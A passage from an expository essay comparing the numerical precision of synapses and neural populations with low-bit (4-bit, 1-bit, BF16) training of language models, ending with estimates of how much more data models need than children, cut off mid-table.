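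Dendrites combine graded signals in complicated ways before a neuron fires. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured this complexity by training artificial networks to imitate a pyramidal cell from the cortex. The networks received the same incoming spikes as the cell and had to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the cell would fire. They needed five to eight layers to do this well. When the researchers removed the cell's NMDA receptors, channels whose effect depends on the voltage already present, one hidden layer was enough.

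This result shows that one neuron can do work that takes many artificial units, because its inputs interact in complicated ways. People sometimes cite it as evidence that neurons do something computers can't, but the network that imitated the neuron ran on a digital computer with rounded numbers. A function can be complicated without requiring high numerical precision, as with the rules of chess, which involve no fractions. The imitated neuron was itself a computer simulation, so the experiment can't show whether real neurons depend on some detail that the simulation left out. The result does suggest that, to match a brain, an artificial network would need more units than the brain has neurons.

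### How finely the brain sets a synapse

The ideal way to measure how precisely learning sets a synapse's strength would be to give two synapses the same experience and compare their strengths. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) found natural cases of this in the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. Sometimes one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite, so both have nearly the same history of incoming and outgoing spikes.

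Most of these synapses sit on spines, tiny bulbs on the dendrite, and stronger synapses tend to have larger spine heads. Bartol and colleagues reconstructed spines from electron microscope images of three rats and compared 17 pairs in which the same axon contacted the same dendrite twice. The two heads in a pair were nearly the same size, with a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083. The coefficient was 0.39 when the same axon contacted two different dendrites. Spine heads varied about 60-fold in volume.

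Bartol and colleagues then asked how many different sizes would fit into that range if an observer could tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, a common standard in studies of perception. Each size has to be about 17% larger than the one before, so

```
number of sizes = log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26
bits            = log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7
```

The steps are proportional to size, so they resemble the spacing between floating-point numbers. A format with three exponent bits and two fraction bits would cover roughly the same range with about the same precision.

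Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the tissue from one of the rats, using 10 pairs and all 288 complete spine heads. They sorted the heads by size into bins, each as wide as the typical difference within a pair. The heads filled 24 bins, with a standard error of 5.4. This would correspond to 4.59 bits if every size were equally common, but some sizes are more common than others, so the estimate for the actual spines is 4.1 bits.

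The 2015 method is sensitive to extreme values. When Samavat and colleagues added one very large spine from another study, the 2015 method's count rose from 26 sizes to 39, while their own method's count rose only from 24 to 25. They also used a larger coefficient of variation, 0.12. Most of the increase probably comes from a different formula for the standard deviation of a pair, since the two common formulas differ by a factor of √2. With 0.12, the 2015 method would give about 19 sizes, or 4.2 bits.

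Both studies probably overstate how much a synapse's size reveals about its history. Under a 69% standard, the observer is wrong almost a third of the time, and two synapses with the same history can easily fall into different bins. Shannon's capacity formula, which accounts for such errors, gives only about 2.3 bits for Samavat and colleagues' data, assuming that the logarithms of both the sizes and the noise follow bell curves. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* uses another method on several sets of spines and reports 1.9 to 3.4 bits, or between 4 and 10 distinguishable states.

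### Why size may mislead

Spine size is also an imperfect measure of a synapse's strength. *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity* describes the correlation between spine volume and the receiving cell's response as strong but not perfect. Synapses might be more precise than the spine studies suggest, because errors in reconstructing spines make matched pairs look less alike, and a synapse may store information in chemical changes that don't affect the spine's volume.

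Other evidence suggests that much of the variation in synapse size stores no information. In *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*, Dvorkin and Ziv (2016) labelled synapses between cultured rat neurons with a fluorescent protein and photographed them every half hour for days. They estimated that about 40% of the changes in size followed from a synapse's particular history of activity, another 10% affected the whole cell, and about 50% were spontaneous. Cultured neurons differ from those in a living brain, but Dvorkin and Ziv note that synapses in the cortex of adult mice fluctuate at least as much.

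In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022) mapped 1,960 synapses between neurons of one type in a mouse's visual cortex, including 160 pairs in which two synapses joined the same two cells. The synapse sizes fitted a model with two states, small and large, plus smooth variation around each. Both synapses in a pair were usually in the same state, even when they were far apart, but the smooth variation in their sizes was unrelated. If the cells' shared activity sets only the state, it stores at most one bit in each synapse, and the smooth variation may be random drift. However, the two states disappeared when they included synapses from other types of cell, and they don't rule out that local activity causes some of the smooth variation.

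Even if a synapse stores 4.7 bits, the brain can't write or read them quickly. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many incoming spikes a synapse must average over to match the precision they measured, counting only the randomness of transmitter release. If each spike has a 20% chance of releasing transmitter, it takes 581 spikes, which is nearly 10 minutes at one spike a second or 23 seconds at 25 a second. They add that the stored strength can't be read from a single spike either, because the response to it varies so much.

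In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) calculated how much information a neuron can store if its synapses have only a limited number of possible strengths. Below a critical number of synapses per neuron, which they describe as comparable to the numbers in real brains, such synapses stored about as much as continuous synapses with no limit on their strength. So even if real synapses do vary continuously, that may add little to the brain's memory capacity.

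### What pooling adds

A group of neurons can represent a quantity more precisely than any one of them. If N neurons all signal the same value and their noise is independent, averaging their signals divides the noise by √N, which adds ½ log₂N bits. Averaging 100 neurons makes the noise ten times smaller and adds about 3.3 bits. As with Sarpeshkar's analog circuits, each further bit takes four times as many neurons.

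The gain is much smaller if the neurons share some of their noise, for example because they receive input from the same cells. Averaging can't remove the shared part. The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.1 between the noise in any two neurons.

| Neurons averaged | Bits gained, independent noise | Bits gained, correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
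| 10,000 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 1.7 |

Poznanski argued against Eliasmith that networks of neurons reduce noise by pooling, so noise can't be crucial to how the brain represents information. Eliasmith replied that a population of neurons is more precise than a single neuron, but its precision is still limited.

Pooling also takes many neurons to add a little precision. If 100 neurons can each represent a value to 3 bits, together they can represent one value to about 6.3 bits. They could instead represent 100 separate values to 3 bits each, or 300 bits in total. If all 86 billion neurons in a human brain signalled the same value with independent noise, their average would be precise to about 21 bits, compared with 24 for an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number.

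## Whether coarser numbers make artificial networks learn worse

Engineers can change how coarsely a computer rounds its numbers without changing the rest of a network, so they can test whether rounding limits learning. If the discarded digits matter, a network should learn much worse with fewer bits per number and better with more. Engineers have run this test many times, mainly to save money, because chips multiply shorter numbers faster and with less energy.

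Most of the tests involve language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next token (usually a word or part of one) in a text. The table lists the common floating-point formats. Each also has one bit for the sign.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Gap between neighbouring numbers just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 |
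| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 |
| 8-bit (one version) | 4 | 3 | 0.125 |
| 4-bit | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

FP16 and BF16 both have 16 bits, but BF16 uses fewer of them for the fraction so that it can represent both larger and smaller numbers. Developers have usually trained large language models in BF16, and 8-bit training is now common too.

### Training with four-bit numbers

A 4-bit floating-point number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. That makes 15 different values, fewer than the 26 sizes that Bartol and colleagues estimated for a synapse. To represent other values, each small block of numbers shares a scale factor that multiplies them. In NVFP4, a format from the chip maker NVIDIA, a block contains 16 numbers and its scale factor takes 8 bits, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average. If the largest number in a block is 0.12, the scale factor is 0.02, and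 every number in the block is rounded to 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 or 0.12, with either sign. A weight of 0.047 becomes 0.04, an error of 15%.

NVIDIA used this format to train a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens (*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, 2025). It also trained the same model with 8-bit numbers for comparison. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did slightly better on mathematics (86.9% against 86.2%) and slightly worse on programming (56.7% against 59.5%).

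Exam scores vary too much from run to run to reveal small differences. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, trained two other models three times each with the same 4-bit recipe. The highest and lowest MMLU-Pro scores differed by about 6% for one model and 10% for the other, so the near-tie in NVIDIA's run was partly luck. Text-prediction error is a more sensitive measure. In NVIDIA's run, the 4-bit model's error was less than 1% higher than the 8-bit model's for most of training and just over 1.5% higher at the end.

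Agrusa and colleagues compared 4-bit training recipes with training in BF16, a 16-bit format, on up to a trillion tokens. Their best recipe finished with less than 1.2% more error than BF16 for a model with 8 billion weights, and less than 0.81% more for a model with 30 billion weights, which uses about 3 billion of them for any one token. Repeated runs differed by less than 0.1%, so the gap is real, but it is small given that the 4-bit numbers use about a quarter as many bits.

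Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) measured how many more examples a coarser network needs, which a gap in error doesn't directly show. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, they trained a model with 8 billion weights until it reached a fixed level of error and counted the tokens. In each training step, a layer does three large multiplications. The first computes the layer's output, the second passes the slope of the error back to the previous layer, and the third computes the slope for the layer's own weights. The table gives the extra text the model needed, compared with 8-bit training.

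| Multiplications in 4 bits | No correction | With a fixed rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 8–9% | 8–9% |
| Output and slopes passed back | 10–11% | 10–11% |
| All three | 26–27% | 8–9% |

The rotation replaces a group of 16 or 32 numbers with sums and differences of those numbers. This spreads out any unusually large number, which would otherwise require a large scale for its block and make the smaller numbers round to zero. Rotating both sides of a multiplication in the same way doesn't change the exact answer.

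In the earlier mushroom example, the faster learner needed 20 photographs and the slower one needed 2,000. With 9% more data, the faster learner would need about 22, and with 27% more, about 25.

Training can also fail at 4 bits, but the number of bits may not be the cause. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (Taghian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared NVFP4 with a Huawei format that also averages 4.5 bits per number, simulating both on 16-bit hardware. Training with Huawei's format worked without extra measures and ended with 1.55% more error than training at full precision. Training with NVFP4 failed unless each whole table of numbers had an additional 32-bit scale factor, which NVIDIA treats as part of the format. The two formats arrange their values differently, and that difference alone determined whether training succeeded.

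### What stays at higher precision

"4-bit training" is a loose name for these runs. In NVIDIA's run, only the inputs to the large multiplications had 4 bits, and only in most of the layers. Several other parts of the computation kept more:

- The stored copy of every weight had 32 bits, as did the slopes for the weights and the running averages that training uses to set the size of each update.
- The chip added up the products inside each multiplication at higher precision than 4 bits.
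- The first two blocks of layers and the last eight, which contained 16% of the layers that do the large multiplications, used 16 bits.
- The table that turns tokens into numbers, the output layer, and attention (the part that determines how strongly each token affects the others) used 16 or 32 bits.

Some of these exceptions are necessary. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports that training fails if every large multiplication uses 4 bits, because the last few layers need a wider range and finer steps. Training remained stable in a test that kept only the last four blocks at 16 bits, so the run could have used 4 bits more widely than it did.

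Agrusa and colleagues found the same problem with their improved recipe. With all its layers in 4 bits, their 8-billion-weight model trained normally for about 300 billion tokens and then failed. Keeping the last 15% of the network in BF16 prevented the failure. The ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. Short experiments can therefore make low precision look safer than it is.

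Networks can do most of their arithmetic with 15 values and a shared scale, but these runs don't show that they can learn with nothing finer. This weakens the view that precision is irrelevant. It supports the argument for continuity less, because that argument depends on more digits than any computer can store, and the most precise numbers in these runs had only 32 bits.

### Why updates need more precision than use

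A trained network can work with approximate weights because its output depends on sums of thousands of products, and many of the rounding errors cancel. Training needs more precision because it repeatedly changes each weight by a very small amount. Just above 1.0, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart, so if an update adds 0.001 to a weight of 1.0, the result rounds back to 1.0. Five hundred such updates should raise the weight to 1.5, but the computer rounds each one away and the weight stays at 1.0.

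One solution is to store the weight in 32 bits and round a copy for use, as NVIDIA did. Another is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. For a number w between neighbouring values w₋ and w₊, the rule is

```
round up to w₊    with probability (w − w₋) / (w₊ − w₋)
round down to w₋  otherwise
```

In the example, the computer raises the weight to 1.0078 with a probability of about 13% and otherwise leaves it at 1.0, so the average result is exactly 1.001. After 500 updates the weight is about 1.5, give or take 0.06. In Elliott's proposal, synapses also change in jumps of a fixed size, with a probability that depends on spike timing.

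Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, studied updates lost to rounding in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Each update at this stage changes a weight by roughly one millionth. The median weight in their smallest model was 0.025, and near that value a BF16 weight has to move by about 61 millionths before it rounds to a different number. A format would need 13 fraction bits to register a single update to the median weight, and BF16 has 7. After four updates, 1.16% of the BF16 weights had changed, compared with 9.21% of the FP16 weights.

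As a result, the model needed more rounds of practice to reach a given success rate with the coarser BF16 than with FP16, even though the training kept a 32-bit copy of every weight in which small updates could accumulate. Nazemi and colleagues then simulated versions of BF16 with 8, 9 and 10 fraction bits, and each added bit made learning faster.

The problem also has a simple remedy. Stochastic rounding to ordinary BF16 let models of 1.5, 14 and 30 billion weights learn as fast as they did with FP16. Doubling the size of the updates also worked, but it moved the model about one and a half times as far from its starting point. On two mathematics exams, the model trained with ordinary rounding usually caught up later.

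Other experiments stored the weights in BF16, with no 32-bit copy. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), stochastic rounding brought such a model close to the performance of one with 32-bit weights. *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (2025) reports better results from this method than from the usual mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adds evidence that lost updates are the cause. With ordinary rounding, the best step size was larger for BF16 weights than for 32-bit weights, as expected if small updates are lost. Stochastic rounding lowered it to the 32-bit level.

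The evidence for stochastic rounding at 4 bits is mixed. NVIDIA's recipe needs it for the slopes. Cim and colleagues' model failed to reach the target when they used stochastic rounding with all three multiplications in 4 bits. Taghian and colleagues found that it helped two formats but harmed Huawei's. Stochastic rounding removes a consistent error but adds noise, and with only 15 values the noise can be the larger problem.

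### Fewer bits as fewer weights

Researchers predict how well a language model will do with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs:

```
error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β
```

N is the number of weights (parameters), D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results. The second term falls as the model grows, and the third falls as the amount of training text grows. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

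Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits to this formula. They trained 465 models with between 3 and 16 bits, and found that lowering the precision of the weights had much the same effect as removing some of them. A model with N weights of P bits each acts like one with a smaller, "effective" number of weights:

```
N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))
```

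The constant γ measures how quickly extra bits stop helping. The fit for weights gave γ = 2.67, so each additional 2.67 bits divides the missing fraction by e (about 2.7). The full fit also shifts the curve slightly, because its exponent is 0.30 − P/γ. Rounding the activations, which are the values that units pass to one another, multiplies N by another factor of the same kind, and so does rounding the values that attention stores.

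The table gives the effective number of weights as a fraction of the actual number. All the values come from published fits. The first two columns follow from the constants of Kumar and colleagues, and the last comes from *QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a later method designed for very low precision.

| Bits | Kumar: weights only | Kumar: weights, activations and attention | Panferov: weights and activations |
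|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tested | not tested | 0.02 |
| 2 | not tested | not tested | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.56 | unstable | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The two methods differ by more than a factor of three at 4 bits, although they aren't perfectly comparable because Kumar and colleagues also rounded attention. Panferov and colleagues chose the scale of each block more carefully and rotated the numbers before rounding. Better rounding methods can therefore recover much of what a network loses at 4 bits.

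The formula also predicts only a small effect on error. With the constants that Kumar and colleagues fitted, a model with a billion weights and 20 billion tokens of training text has a predicted error of 3.05 with 16-bit weights and 3.08 with 4-bit weights. Either 43% more weights or about 60% more text would make up the difference. The extra text needed is more than Cim and colleagues measured, but the constants come from models with at most 220 million weights and a simpler rounding method.

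Precision appears only in the second term of this formula, which suggests that coarse numbers make a network effectively smaller without making its examples less useful. The evidence for this is weaker than the formula makes it look. Kumar and colleagues also tried a version in which lower precision reduces the effective amount of data instead. On runs they had held back, that version explained 74% of the variation in error, compared with 82% for the version that reduces the effective number of weights and 84% for one that reduces both. They also rounded only the first of the three multiplications, whereas in Cim and colleagues' experiment, rounding the slopes for the weights added the most to the amount of text needed.

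Rounding a network after training is riskier than training it with rounded numbers. Kumar and colleagues found that the damage grows as a model of a given size is trained on more text, probably because the model packs more information into each weight. If the weights are rounded to few enough bits, more training before the rounding can make the rounded model worse. This effect becomes noticeable at around 5 bits in models with well over a thousand training tokens per weight. So networks come to depend on some of their digits, but they can learn to do without them if the rounding happens during training.

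### Training with one bit

Panferov and colleagues trained models with up to 800 million weights, using one bit for each weight and activation. Training was stable, but their fit to the results implied that it would take about 50 of these weights to match one 16-bit weight. That is about 50 bits of storage, compared with 5.7 bits at 4-bit precision and 7.8 bits at 8-bit precision, so 4-bit precision made the best use of memory.

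One bit works much better if only the weights are that coarse. In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) trained three models whose weights take up about the same memory, and left the activations at 16 bits.

| Test | 4 billion 16-bit weights | 12 billion 4-bit weights | 31 billion 1-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 33.2% | 50.9% | 51.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27.9% | 48.5% | 45.3% |
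| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 15.2% | 18.3% |

Both coarse models beat the 16-bit model on all twelve tests. This shows that a fixed amount of memory works better when it holds many coarse weights than when it holds fewer fine ones. It doesn't show that a 1-bit weight is as good as a 16-bit one, because the coarse models had many more weights and so also did more arithmetic for each token.

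In both studies, the training procedure kept an unrounded copy of each weight and applied the updates to that copy. The finished network can work with one bit per weight, but training stored more than one bit for each.

### Whether more than 16 bits helps

For ordinary language-model training, going from 16 bits to 32 seems to add very little. Kumar and colleagues' formula predicts that it would reduce the billion-weight model's error by about 0.015%, but the formula levels off by design, so it can't be strong evidence that the benefit levels off too. They also trained models with 4 to 32 bits on the same total budget, so models with more bits had fewer weights, and those with around 7 or 8 bits did best. Nazemi and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which training with BF16 multiplications and 32-bit stored weights progressed much like training entirely in 32 bits.

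More bits sometimes help. In Nazemi and colleagues' study, networks learned faster with a simulated 19-bit format than with 16-bit BF16, but they also learned faster with 16-bit FP16, which has the same 10 fraction bits as the simulated format. The next experiments test exact arithmetic, which is a stronger case. None of these studies went above 32 bits, so the claim that the benefit stops there is based on theory and on how quickly the benefit shrinks below 32 bits.

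### Arithmetic with long numbers

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, proved that precision can limit what a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can do. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits for each internal value can add two numbers of any length if its size grows with the square of that length. But to add a long list of numbers, or to multiply two long ones, its size would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the length.

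The network has difficulty because intermediate totals become too large for its individual units to store. In a sum of a thousand numbers, a single column of digits can add up to 9,000, which takes 14 bits to store. A 4-bit unit can't hold that total, so the network has to spread it across many units, and a network with a fixed number of layers can't do this efficiently.

A few more bits per number remove the problem, because doubling the length of the list adds one bit to the largest column total. The number of bits required therefore grows with the logarithm of the input's length. With that many bits, a transformer of fixed size can add lists of any length, and one whose size grows with the square of the input's length can multiply. For an input of 100,000 tokens the logarithm is about 17, and Feng and colleagues treat 32-bit numbers as sufficient in practice.

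Small transformers trained to add three binary numbers stayed almost perfect when they used 32-bit numbers, but the accuracy of those using BF16 fell sharply between 7 and 10 digits. The gap was larger for multiplication. The BF16 networks may have done worse because updates were lost in training as well as because they had too little room for totals, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause that the theorems describe. In a separate test, reducing an existing language model from 16 bits to 4 lowered its accuracy at adding three numbers by up to nearly 20%.

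The theorems apply to a network that writes out the answer immediately. A network can instead store its intermediate totals in the text before answering, as a person doing long multiplication keeps them on paper.

### Rules that averages can't reveal

Precision can also determine which rules a network can learn. The standard example is parity. Suppose each input is a string of 50 random bits, and its label is 1 if a hidden set of positions contains an odd number of 1s. There are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible sets.

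A learner that can examine individual examples needs only about 60 of them, because each gives one equation about the hidden positions, and 60 random equations almost always have just one solution. If the learner can only measure averages over many examples, it has almost no chance. Any wrong set of positions predicts the label correctly exactly half the time, even if it differs from the right set in a single position, so averages can't be used to tell whether a guess is close.

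Learning theorists call these two kinds of learning PAC learning (for "probably approximately correct") and statistical-query learning. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues asked which kind a network can do when it learns by following slopes, in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021). Training usually averages the slopes over a batch of b examples before each update, so each example contributes only 1/b of the average. If the computer rounds the average to multiples of ρ, and ρ is much larger than 1/b, that contribution can vanish.

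Abbe and colleagues proved a result in each direction:

- If b × ρ is less than 1/8, some network trained in this way can learn anything that a learner with access to individual examples can.
- If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², where n is the number of input bits, no network trained in this way can do better than a learner that measures averages.

The results leave open what happens between these two conditions. Under the first, 4 bits after the binary point are enough when the network learns from one example at a time. Each doubling of the batch adds one bit, so 13 bits are enough for a batch of a thousand and 23 for a batch of a million.

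These proofs use networks built specially to imitate another learning method, and an ordinary network might not find the same rule. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2022 result in which a network trained in a more ordinary way learns a parity of a few bits by amplifying a very faint initial signal, and the proof requires high-precision slopes. The imitation can also take many more steps than the original method, so the theorem is about what a network can learn and doesn't guarantee that it will need as few examples.

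Abbe and colleagues' first result also covers exact real numbers, for which ρ is zero. In this setting, a learner with 13 bits and batches of a thousand examples can therefore learn anything that a learner with unlimited digits can.

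## How many more examples current models need than people

By late 2026, digital computers had learned to do things that few people can. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that in 2023 a language model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 a model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

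Nobody has yet found a limit in mathematics that rounding places on what a computer can learn. The usual criticism of digital learners is that they need too much data for each skill. Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, describes babies as much faster and more efficient than language models at learning language. Babies are slower in calendar time, since developers train a model in months and a child takes years to talk well, but the child hears far fewer words than the model is trained on.

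### Counting words

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates how many words people hear and read. A child surrounded by talk hears up to about a million words a month, or 60 million in five years. A child who hears little gets about 100,000 a month, or 6 million in five years. By age 20, the first child has heard about 200 million words. Reading two or three books a week for 10 to 15 years adds about 10 million words a year, which brings the total to around 400 million. A 20-year-old who heard little speech and didn't read much has encountered about 30 million.

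Other estimates fall within this range. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers compete to train the best language model on a small amount of text. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* gives the limits as 10 million and 100 million words and compares them with what a child hears up to age 13. Wilcox et al. (2025), who ran the challenge, describe this as the amount available to a typical human learner. Frank's monthly rates give 16 million to 156 million words by that age.

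In June 2026, Patel separately estimated in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, at 2,000 words an hour, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The table compares people with two models, one trained on 1 trillion tokens (Frank's figure for Chinchilla, a 2022 model) and one trained on 100 trillion.

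| Person | Words heard or read | Ratio for 1 trillion tokens | Ratio for 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 5, little talk | 6 million | 170,000 | 17 million |
| Age 20, little talk or reading | 30 million | 33,000 | 3.3 million |
| Age 5, much talk | 60 million | 17,000 | 1.7 million |
| Age 13, BabyLM's figure | 100 million | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Adult, Patel's figure | 200 million | 5,000 | 500,000 |
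| Age 20, heavy reader | 400 million | 2,500 | 250,000 |

The table counts each word as one token. An English word is closer to one and a third tokens, so the true ratios are about a quarter lower, which hardly matters at this scale. By comparison, the coarsest 4-bit arithmetic in the rounding experiments raised the amount of text a model needed by 27%.

The last column is a hundred times the one before it because developers now use more text, not because models have become worse learners. Text is cheap, and training on more of it makes a better model. A leading model also learns more than any 20-year-old knows, including dozens of languages, most programming languages, and a good deal of law and medicine. A fair ratio would use the amount of text a model needs to learn what one 20-year-old knows, and nobody has measured that.

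Frank also points out that researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help, but give language models complex problems in text. A model might therefore look better or worse than a child for reasons unrelated to how either learned.

There is still good evidence that current models need far more examples than people. Even a child who hears little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human-sized amounts of text produced incoherent continuations at best and couldn't learn a new task from examples. Adults who pass most of the tests given to language models have also read only a tiny fraction of the amount of text the models were trained on.

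Patel adds that models remain inefficient after they have read all this text. Companies hire at least hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new professional skill. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a single practice problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might try it once or twice. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. This is a better argument than the word counts because both the model and the person already know a great deal. But the number of experts depends on what companies choose to buy, and they may pay for a hundred to get a small gain in reliability.

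### Sixteen years before the first driving lesson

The ratio is even larger for driving. Patel notes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles using its driving software. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or 17 million times the teenager's practice.

But the teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects move, what pedestrians tend to do and what road signs mean. Counting all those waking hours, about 88,000, lowers the ratio to about 3,800, which agrees with Patel's estimate of at least a thousand to ten thousand times. The same calculation for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and has covered about 200 million miles on public roads, gives a ratio of only about 75.

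Neither company's mileage measures how much driving its software needed to learn. Cars keep adding miles after they can drive, and a company may use only a small part of its recordings for training. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which the road figure leaves out. The companies want a car that crashes much less often than a new teenage driver, so they need data on rare events that the teenager has never met. The network that steers the car also has to fit on a small onboard computer, so it may need more data than a larger network would.

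Even counting the teenager's childhood, the two learners aren't equal. No developer has shown a system that can learn to drive from 20 hours at the wheel after the equivalent of 16 years of watching, reading and playing. Similarly, Patel observes that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended work.

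### What a child takes in through the eyes

A child gets much more than words. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has already received far more data through the eyes than a language model gets from text:

```
2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 waking hours
  ≈ 1,150 terabytes
```

LeCun compared the child's data with a model's 10 trillion tokens, which at two bytes each come to 20 terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). By that count, the child has had nearly 60 times as much data as the model.

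Ten bytes (80 bits) per second for each fibre is probably too high. In 2006, Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human retina, with about a million output cells, sends roughly 10 million bits a second, or 10 bits a second for each fibre. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so doubling the figure for the second eye counts much of the information twice. The corrected rows below assume that the second eye adds 20%, which is a guess.

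| Estimate | Visual data by age 4 | Text data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1,150 TB | 20 TB (10 trillion tokens) | 58 |
| Corrected retina | 86 TB | 20 TB (10 trillion tokens) | 4.3 |
| Corrected retina, more text | 86 TB | 80 TB (40 trillion tokens) | 1.1 |
| Corrected retina, more text, compressed | 86 TB | 20 TB (40 trillion tokens) | 4.3 |

Some developers of open models had used 40 trillion tokens by 2026. The last row adjusts for how predictable text is. If English carries about one bit of information per letter, a four-letter token carries about 4 bits instead of the 16 a computer uses to store it. By age 12, the visual total reaches about 300 terabytes, or 15 times the compressed text.

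On this measure, a child receives at least as much data as a model. But the result depends almost entirely on how one converts sight into tokens. At two bytes per token, 300 terabytes is 150 trillion tokens, whereas Patel puts all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions. Using 256 tokens to describe one image for every waking second would produce about 90 billion by age 18, which is within Patel's range. Most of what the retina sends is also repetitive, since a child may look at the same wall for minutes, and nobody knows how much of it is new information. Many leading models now learn from images and video too, so a complete comparison would also have to count that data.

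The objection from blindness avoids the conversion problem. By most counts, nearly all sensory data reaching the brain is visual, yet people born blind learn language and reason as well as anyone else, apart from tasks that depend on sight. If the quantity of data explained how people learn so much from so few words, people born blind should need far more words or learn far less. Patel makes this argument about blind and deaf people. It applies even more strongly to people born both deaf and blind, some of whom have earned university degrees while learning only through touch, smell, taste and movement.

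Patel goes further and claims deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. That is doubtful for deaf children who grow up among fluent signers, because they may see nearly as much language as hearing children hear. Deaf children who get little language of any kind in their first years often have lasting trouble with grammar, which suggests the amount of early language matters.

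Blind people learn without a huge stream of visual data, but that doesn't show that words alone would be enough. A blind child can hold a cup, drop it and hear an adult name it. That experience may make each word much more informative than the same word in a text file, even though it adds few bits.

### How much an unlimited model would save

Larger models usually need less text to reach the same error, and the brain is larger than any current model if each synapse counts as a weight. Patel assumes that the brain has 100 trillion synapses and a leading model has 5 trillion weights, a ratio of 20. But Patel argues that matching the brain's size would not let a model learn from as little text as a person does, because even unlimited weights would cut the text needed only about tenfold.

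This follows from the scaling law introduced earlier, for a model with N weights and D training tokens:

```
error above the minimum = A/N^α + B/D^β
```

The amount of computing a training run needs is roughly proportional to N × D. A developer who wants the lowest error for a fixed budget should stop adding weights when 1% more weights would reduce the error by exactly as much as the lost 1% of text would raise it. At that point

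```
α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β
```

so the part of the error due to limited weights is β/α times the part due to limited text. The two together come to

```
(1 + β/α) × B/D^β
```

With unlimited weights, the first part disappears. The model can then allow the text part to grow until it equals the old total, and it reaches that point with less text, D′:

```
B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)
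```

The Chinchilla paper reports α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which gives 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5, so Patel's "about ten" is a fair rounding. The same formula gives the saving for smaller increases in size.

| Weights, compared with the starting model | Text needed for the same error |
|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1/3.7 |
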